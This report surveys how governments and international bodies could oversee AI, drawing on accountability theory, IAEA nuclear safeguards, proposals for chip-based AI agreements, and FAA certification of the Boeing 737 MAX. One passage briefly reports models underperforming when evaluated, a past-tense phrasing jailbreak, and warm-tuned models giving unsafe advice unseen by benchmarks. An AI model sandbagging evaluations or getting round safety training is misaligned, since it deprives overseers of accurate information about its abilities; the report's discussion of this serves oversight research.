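# How Governments and International Bodies Oversee AI Development

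## What public oversight of a technology involves

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring from outside what the makers and users of AI systems do, judging it against a standard, and acting on that judgment. Governments do this through their own agencies and together through international bodies. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI models, especially frontier models, the most capable at any given time. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The rest of the oversight concerns narrower systems, such as programs that score credit applicants.

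The bodies that oversee AI are either new or are older regulators with a new task. Policymakers have often looked to aviation and nuclear safety as models. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, in a chapter of UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), doubts that these models transfer well. Aviation and nuclear oversight depends on engineers being able to specify a machine completely and trace why it fails, while an AI system's behaviour results from training on data and can change with new data and new uses. This is a good reason to be careful about copying the older fields' technical standards, but a weaker reason not to borrow their institutions, because getting a powerful organisation to explain itself is much the same problem in any industry.

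### Explaining, answering and facing consequences

Mark Bovens's public administration paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". Bovens had European officials and agencies in mind, but the scheme applies equally well to a company answering to a regulator.

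Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

An audit office can typically go through an agency's books, question the people who run it and publish a finding that they wasted money, but it usually cannot make the agency change anything. Forcing a change requires a parliament willing to press the minister, and a minister willing to press the head of the agency.

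An oversight body without formal sanctions still has some influence. Bovens counts informal consequences, such as bad publicity, alongside fines and penalties, and points out that ombudsmen with no formal sanctions can be very effective at getting redress. *Congress in the Administrative State* provides some quantitative support from the United States. It finds that agency infractions raised in congressional oversight hearings were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar infractions that were not. But it also finds that hearings are most likely when Congress can credibly threaten new legislation, so agencies may be responding to that threat as much as to the questions.

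Openness alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. A company that posts a safety document on its website informs the public without answering to anyone in particular. Control is broader than accountability, which concerns past conduct. A government that orders a company in advance to do something controls it without asking for any account. Licensing combines control and accountability. The applicant has to explain its product, and the regulator can ask questions and refuse the license, which Bovens would count as a consequence.

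### Levels of oversight, and the state as a user of AI

National bodies belong to one state and act under its law. Spain, for example, has set up an Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence with powers across sectors. International bodies let states cooperate while each keeps its right to refuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, inspects nuclear material in countries that have agreed to inspections. Supranational bodies make decisions that bind member states and companies directly, as the European Commission can through its AI Office.

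Whether oversight is national or international matters because AI models cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reproduces a count in which close to nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China. Regulators elsewhere therefore deal mostly with products whose makers are abroad. When countries act separately, firms can move to wherever the rules are loosest. Acting together requires countries to give up some sovereignty and some room to experiment, and the negotiations can be slow.

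Sometimes public oversight covers the government itself. In another chapter of the UNESCO volume, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy notes that governments use AI to manage public benefits, support law enforcement and allocate health resources, among other things. In these cases the state both uses the technology and supplies the overseer's budget and powers, and a person who gets a wrong decision from a benefits office cannot switch to another provider. The bodies that oversee governments also tend to be different. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how to design AI institutions, gives as examples the European Ombudsman, the European Court of Auditors, and the inspectors general who audit and investigate US federal agencies.

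*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that as AI does more of the work of government, accountability may become more necessary, and also more feasible if people can examine an AI system's reasoning in ways they cannot examine an official's. The claim about feasibility depends on methods that are still unreliable. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input to a model leads to a particular output.

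### Choices in designing an overseer

A government can require its approval before a product goes on sale, or it can let companies sell freely and take action against them if something goes wrong. Requiring approval can prevent harm, which matters most when the harm would be large or irreversible. But it depends on tests that predict how the product will behave in use, and for AI those tests are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuning made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Other researchers bypassed a model's safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In some experiments, models performed worse under evaluation than in other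 settings, so a test can understate a model's abilities.

Enforcement after harm has occurred doesn't require predicting the harm, but it does require proof that someone's decision caused it. The records of how the company managed the risk are mostly private. The fault may also lie with any of several parties, including the developer of the model, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed the application, or the user. Bovens calls this difficulty "the problem of many hands" when it arises in large public organisations. Waiting for harm works for products whose failures are small, frequent and easy to trace, but it works poorly for a frontier model if the worst failures turn out to be rare and large.

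An overseer also has to decide how to look for problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress watches federal agencies, contrasts "police patrols" with "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the overseer looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In a fire-alarm system, it relies on citizens and interest groups to find them. It gives these groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and responds when somebody complains.

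Magazinnik's MIT lecture *The Bureaucracy* (2020) explains why legislators would prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators want re-election, so they want credit for fixing problems that voters care about. Alarms direct them to those problems and leave the work of monitoring to other people. Congress may therefore have good control of its agencies even if it seldom patrols. This holds only if the alarms work, and Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* notes that there is little evidence on who pulls them and which ones get Congress to act.

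Oversight that relies on people to raise alarms looks hard to apply to AI. Someone denied a loan by an AI system may have no way to tell that the system made a mistake. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they offer the public, and only employees are close enough to those models to raise an alarm. Several governments have begun to require incident reporting (telling an authority when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong) and to protect whistleblowers, which gives authorities a way to learn about problems the public cannot see.

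Governments also have to decide whether to create a dedicated AI agency, as Spain did, or give the work to data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies and industry regulators. A single agency can concentrate scarce expertise. Stix thinks that building one from scratch may be quicker and cheaper than changing an old institution, but that a large institution may adapt more slowly than a network of small ones. Existing regulators, as Rotenberg points out, already know how to handle complaints and run investigations. But they apply different criteria, so a company overseen by several of them may get different decisions. A government can combine the two approaches. Spain's agency works alongside the specialist regulators for banking, insurance and elections, presumably because a bank that uses AI to make loans still needs to be regulated as a bank.

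### Difficulties that any overseer meets

Whatever choices a government makes about oversight, the overseer will know less than the company. Political scientists treat this information asymmetry as part of the principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) but cannot watch the work closely, so the agent can cut corners unnoticed. AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or protecting intellectual property. Outsiders cannot easily learn it by building a similar model, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

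An overseer with access to every document a company holds would be better informed but would still be working from incomplete science. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and nobody can yet offer the quantified assurances of reliability that mature safety-critical industries often have to give.

Overseers that depend on industry for their knowledge risk regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve those they regulate. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture. Some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators expertise and information about what companies are doing. In the classic model, which goes back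 to Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules that keep out new competitors. Later scholars extended the idea to firms that press for weak rules or none.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and which standards become the default. Thirteen described direct advocacy, ten described influence through academic research, and nine described the selective release of information. These impressions from a small group outside the industry suggest where to look for regulatory capture, but they cannot measure how much of it there is. The charge is also difficult to prove, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI requires, and some of the companies that make the accusation seem to be acting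 in their own interest. Wei and colleagues propose more technical staff in government and research funding that does not come from industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, draws on experience with tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil, and adds a proposal for binding rules on dealings between officials and companies.

Timing also makes oversight difficult. David Collingridge described the problem in 1980, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to people and institutions having adapted to the technology by then, and to obstruction by those with an interest in its continued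 use.

AI seems to present both halves of the dilemma at once. The best models improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Some rules, for instance, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computation when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Meanwhile, applications in healthcare, finance and education already depend on a small number of models, and repairing those models after deployment disrupts these services.

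Collingridge thought societies could ease the dilemma by preferring decisions that they can correct later, keeping several technical options open and avoiding reliance on a few very large, capital-intensive units. Frontier AI instead relies on a handful of very expensive models. Stix warns that new institutions are also difficult to change once they exist, so a body designed around one year's AI may limit what a government can do about later AI.

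### Five questions to put to an overseer

Bovens asks four questions about any accountability arrangement: who gives the account, to whom, about what, and why the actor feels bound to give it. To compare the overseers of AI, this report asks the same five questions in every case. They differ somewhat from Bovens's and put more weight on information and power.

1. Whom does the body oversee? It may be the developer of a model, a company that builds on the model, or a government department that uses it.
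2. What brings them under oversight? Computation used in training is one possible trigger. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* mentions others, including the risk class of a system, its commercial release, and an actor's place in the supply chain.
3. How does the overseer get its information? An investigator who works from public documents and whatever the company chooses to supply is in a very different position from one with a legal right to internal records.
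4. What can the overseer compel? The answer may be a reply to a letter, a change to a product, a fine or a withdrawal from the market. The power to punish may also sit with a different body from the one that investigates.
5. Who checks the overseer? A regulator is an actor in Bovens's sense as well, and has to answer to some forum of its own, such as a court that can overturn its decisions, a parliament that can question its head, or an auditor.

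## Nuclear safeguards and the proposals to copy them for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted civil nuclear energy since 1957. It also carries out checks, called safeguards, that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards became nearly universal through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Parties may not export nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, to these states unless safeguards apply.

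Since 2023, some politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Whether that is a good idea depends partly on how well the IAEA works.

### How the IAEA checks a state's nuclear material

The IAEA oversees states, and it oversees companies only through them. Once a state without nuclear weapons has signed a safeguards agreement under the NPT, any plant there that has nuclear material is subject to inspection, whoever owns the plant. The operator keeps the records, and the state passes them on to the IAEA.

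Before nuclear material enters a new plant, the state must send the IAEA a declaration describing the building, the material it will hold, the route that material will take, and the methods for tracking it. The IAEA uses this declaration to divide the plant into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and to choose where to take measurements. The state then reports movements into and out of each zone, and the IAEA compares shipments from one zone or country with receipts at the other end.

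Periodically, usually once a year at a large plant, the operator also measures everything on site. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the sum for comparing the result with the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the material that came in, Y is the material that left, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The terms in brackets give the amount of material the plant should have. MUF ("material unaccounted for") is the shortfall. If a plant handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment.

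Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. An intact seal on a container is evidence that nobody has opened it, so inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. They do the same for the core of a running reactor, relying on the records of its contents as long as the seal from the last check is unbroken.

According to NEI Magazine, inspectors count fuel assemblies or containers, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. They also send samples to IAEA laboratories and test the operator's instruments. They need several methods because a state that wants to cheat can falsify records, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

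An inspector who finds a discrepancy can ask for an explanation but cannot seize the material or fine anyone. Serious cases go to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which can call on the state to fix the problem and report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The power to punish therefore belongs to a political body, and a state allied with a permanent member is less likely to be punished.

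### How much plutonium could go missing

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. Turning separated plutonium into bomb components takes one to three weeks, depending on its chemical form, and the IAEA has aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month.

This goal is very hard to meet at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 7,500 kg, ships out 7,400 kg, and measures 350 kg at the end. According to its books, it should have 400 kg, so MUF is 50 kg. That is six significant quantities, but an inspector could not conclude that any plutonium was missing. The IAEA's glossary puts the expected measurement error for this type of plant at 1%, and 1% of the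 7,500 kg taken in is 75 kg.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, applied this reasoning to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to handle about that much plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, draws on an earlier calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT and on a formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to reveal:

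E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two inventories. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645, and it comes from two requirements:

- False alarms should happen no more than 5% of the time, so the inspector raises an alarm only if MUF is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. At Rokkasho this threshold is about 123 kg.
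- A real loss should set off the alarm 95% of the time, so it has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. This gives about 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

A loss of 8 kg would barely raise the chance of an alarm, from 5% with nothing missing to about 6%. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%. More frequent inventories would help, since less plutonium passes through between them, but by the same formula even a monthly inventory would reliably detect only losses above about 20 kg.

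Rokkasho is still not finished. Its completion has been delayed repeatedly, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news. Japan's utilities expect it to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to SRS Watch (2023), a campaign group. That would lower the detectable loss to about 217 kg.

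Smaller plants have had the same trouble. By 1994, a fuel fabrication plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, apparently because powder had settled in its equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the contents. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment. By late 1996 it had reduced the figure to under 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. However, the plant's material accountants found the first sign of the leak, while several of its safety indicators were not working.

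The formula covers only accounting, so someone trying to carry 200 kg of plutonium out of Rokkasho unnoticed would still have to get past the cameras and seals. The Japanese government makes this point in a reply reported by *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium by the citizens' group CNIC. But safeguards then depend heavily on the cameras and seals, and the IAEA cannot use the accounts to confirm independently that they have worked. Lyman's cases also suggest that unexplained discrepancies can go unresolved for years, partly because the IAEA is reluctant to call them violations.

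The 8 kg figure depends partly on budgets. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the IAEA's advisers proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adopting that figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, at member states' expense. The governments that oversee the agency are also the ones it inspects, so they have some influence over how thoroughly it inspects them.

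### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Accounting only covers the material a state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a site the IAEA was already inspecting.

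The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency found that it could do some of this under its existing agreements but needed fresh consent from each state for the rest, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must report on a wider range of nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment or reprocessing. If they find no sign of undeclared activity anywhere in the country, the IAEA can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and may then reduce routine inspections at some sites.

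The protocol is voluntary, and it doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden plant. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards admitted this. Lyman also thought it unwise to relax accounting at known plants in exchange for broader access, since a state or a terrorist group could take material from those plants.

The IAEA detected North Korea's breach of its safeguards obligations, but enforcement did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992, the IAEA's samples did not match North Korea's declaration of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal and agreed to freeze its programme. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in January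 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Iran is still in the treaty, but the IAEA has lost track of Iran's most sensitive nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade, or about ten significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025, or whether the plant contains nuclear material.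 Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

The US and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, but cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening its nuclear facilities. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador told the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi has answered that access is a legal obligation, and that he raised the matter at the Security Council in October.

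When the Board met again in November, Grossi told it that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Days later, the head of an Iranian parliamentary committee said that several bills for leaving the NPT were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, as RIA Novosti reported in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

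Iran has also complained that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and has asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Inspection data can help an attacker choose targets, so a state that expects an attack has a reason to withhold it.

### Four institutions for AI

The Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, but these early calls contained little detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted publicly in July 2025) is much more detailed. It describes four institutions that could support one another, each rewarding participants with access to advanced AI chips.

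Belfield begins with domestic regulation. Developers would notify their government before any training run above about 10²⁶ computing operations. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run was safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they might need permission to begin. Governments would also set security standards, audit large data centres, and test models before release. Belfield was building partly on a US executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

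An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, check compliance, and help countries share in AI's benefits. Belfield expects it to grow out of joint work by national AI safety institutes and to begin with simple checks, such as confirming that companies have published the safety policies they promised. Inspections of data centres would come much later. Belfield points out that the IAEA's model agreement for inspections under the NPT came thirteen years after the agency's founding.

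The "Secure Chips Agreement" would be the counterpart of the NPT. Members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found to comply with the standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not simply stockpile them and then leave. Finally, the United States and its allies could pool their largest training runs in a joint public-private project at heavily secured sites. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than a race between technology companies or separate national projects.

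The chips agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. Each chip would have a unique identity, and companies would report every sale and transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors could then visit data centres and check a random sample of chips.

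In IAEA terms, chips are items. They can be counted individually, so they avoid the accounting problem at Rokkasho, where material stuck in pipes has to be estimated. They can also be checked by sampling. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, an auditor who asked to see 300 at random would find at least one gap about 95% of the time, however long the register. A few missing chips would not matter much, because a training run at Belfield's threshold needs something like 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, for about three months. But sampling cannot detect chips that never entered the registry, for example because a country made its own. Those would pose the same problem as Iraq's undeclared programme.

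Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 km away. The method is better at confirming that a chip is in the right place than at proving that someone has moved it, because a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

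It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Uranium is dangerous in itself, while the same chip can run a customer service chatbot or help train a frontier model. Chips are more like enrichment centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or, if reconfigured, bomb material. Belfield describes a proposal for sending challenges to randomly chosen chips, on the theory that a chip busy with a secret training run would answer late. This would reveal whether the chip was in use but not what for, so a company could still claim that chips used for secret training were serving customers.

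### Does the analogy hold?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most of the analyses that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and many favour combining parts of several institutions. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even when it fails as a blueprint, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches have already failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The review covers the arguments well, but it left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI, so the opinions in it may be more favourable to the analogy than those of experts generally.

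The analogy is strongest for physical inputs. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Training a frontier model also takes so much electricity that the largest sites are hard to hide. Sceptics reply that chips emit no radiation, so inspectors can't detect them the way they detect uranium. Chips can also be smuggled, and controls give excluded countries a reason to build their own supply. Belfield accepts that this incentive exists, but judged in 2024 that smuggling was small and self-sufficiency years away, which may no longer hold.

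A more serious difficulty is that chips could become a worse measure of danger. Belfield says the proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a dangerous model, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. The significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades because the physics of bombs has not changed, but an AI agency would have to keep revising its threshold and negotiating each change.

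AI models, unlike nuclear material, can also be copied. A thief who steals 8 kg of plutonium has enough for roughly one bomb, and the owner can discover the loss. Stealing a model only requires copying its weights (the numbers that training produces), which leaves the original in place and lets the thief make any number of further copies. If a developer publishes the weights, there is nothing left to safeguard. Belfield proposes acting earlier, during training, when the activity is still large, expensive and visible. That seems right for the training stage, but everything afterwards would depend on the developer's security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the one intended to stop cybercriminals and insiders. Control over chips would still limit how widely a thief could use a stolen model, since running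 it for millions of people takes many chips.

Private ownership looks to me like a weaker objection than its frequency in the literature suggests.

The IAEA already inspects privately run nuclear plants, because the state signs the agreement and then requires the operator to cooperate. This precedent is relevant to AI because companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Belfield expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle than private control. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors only check a random sample of chips for tampering with the monitoring hardware.

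The great powers may also not agree to such controls. The first plan for international control of nuclear technology, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. They see no comparable understanding on AI yet. Belfield replies that the main powers already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce evidence about how large the threat is. This is plausible, but governments can agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do, as they have over North Korea and Iran.

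Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Such an agency could start sooner, and the threat of losing access to chips would give it some leverage over importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These countries might resent a system that divides states into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not, a long-standing complaint of the NPT's critics. The agency also would not inspect Chinese developers.

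The NPT requires full safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA. Most leading AI developers are in those two countries, so copying the nuclear system would not be enough. An AI agency would have to inspect the kind of state in which the IAEA does little inspection. So far, governments have agreed at the global level on a more modest body, a UN scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI and has no inspectors.

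## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the nuclear system, civil aviation has an international body that audits the great powers on the same terms as other countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets common standards for aircraft, airlines, pilots and air traffic control. Since 1999 it has also audited whether each state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to enforce those standards. ICAO cannot fine anyone or ground aircraft, so pressure to improve comes from other states that read its findings. When it reported serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights.

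ICAO audits states' oversight systems, while national and regional regulators certify aircraft designs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies designs for all EU member states, so Airbus applies to EASA and not to the French or German government. Regulators usually accept a foreign certificate after a limited review of their own, so a mistake by the FAA can spread to most of the world.

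A separate body, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates why aircraft crash and recommends changes. The board has no regulatory power, so the FAA must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed takes part.

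### How the FAA certifies a design

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The Special Committee on the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), five experts appointed by the US transportation secretary, divides type certification into eight steps:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design, especially anything new or unusual.
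2. It applies, and the FAA assigns a team.
3. The FAA decides which regulations the design must meet.
4. The manufacturer submits plans for showing that it meets them, through analysis, tests and inspections.
5. Inspectors check that the parts and equipment used in the tests match the design.
6. The FAA or its representatives decide whether each part of the design complies.
7. FAA pilots fly the aircraft to check the manufacturer's data.
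8. A final board confirms that everything is complete, and the FAA issues the certificate.

Most of the delegation happens in the sixth step. Since 1958, the law has let the FAA authorise private individuals, called designees, to make findings on its behalf. In 2005 the FAA created a programme for delegating to whole organisations. Under this programme, a company such as Boeing has a unit of its own employees who represent the FAA. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to inspector general figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

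The FAA delegates partly because of staffing. Its certification service has about 1,340 employees, compared with about 7,500 designees. It also delegates to get current expertise, because engineers who leave industry for the regulator gradually lose touch with the latest technology. Delegation saves time and money too, and slow certification would put US manufacturers at a disadvantage. Canada and the EU also delegate.

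Designees may not approve exemptions or unproven technology. The FAA is supposed to keep those decisions and any others that carry a high risk, but it relies largely on the manufacturer to learn which parts of a design are new or risky.

The process is shorter for a new version of an existing aircraft. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and has since amended the certificate 13 times. For an amendment, it examines only the changes and whatever they affect. Experts told the Special Committee that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The committee still wanted more attention to how changes interact with the rest of the aircraft and with the crew.

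### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position affected how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and some of its documents called the system new. But in June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. They feared that emphasising a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". The House committee found in Boeing's records that one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA approved the plan.

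MCAS then became much more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. Courthouse News reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff had heard about changes to MCAS but the engineers responsible for certification had not.

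Boeing also had evidence that a malfunction could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result with the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of the four designees who knew about it had done so. In 2015, a designee asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. It could, because MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, for a military tanker, used at least two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

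The FAA kept the main safety analyses for MCAS to itself until the last months of the project. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the stabiliser analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it returned the flight computer analysis for corrections and let Boeing approve the final version. It certified the aircraft that March. Over the whole project, the share of certification tasks delegated to Boeing rose from about a third (28 of 87) to almost nine-tenths (79 of 91).

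Keeping more of the work inside the FAA would therefore not have been enough. The agency could have examined MCAS closely for most of the project, but it did not realise how much there was to examine. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Delegation made this harder to correct, because several people who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the problems but had no duty to report them.

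### Two crashes and a grounding

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX on its way to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, which saved the aircraft, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention cutting power to the motor. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

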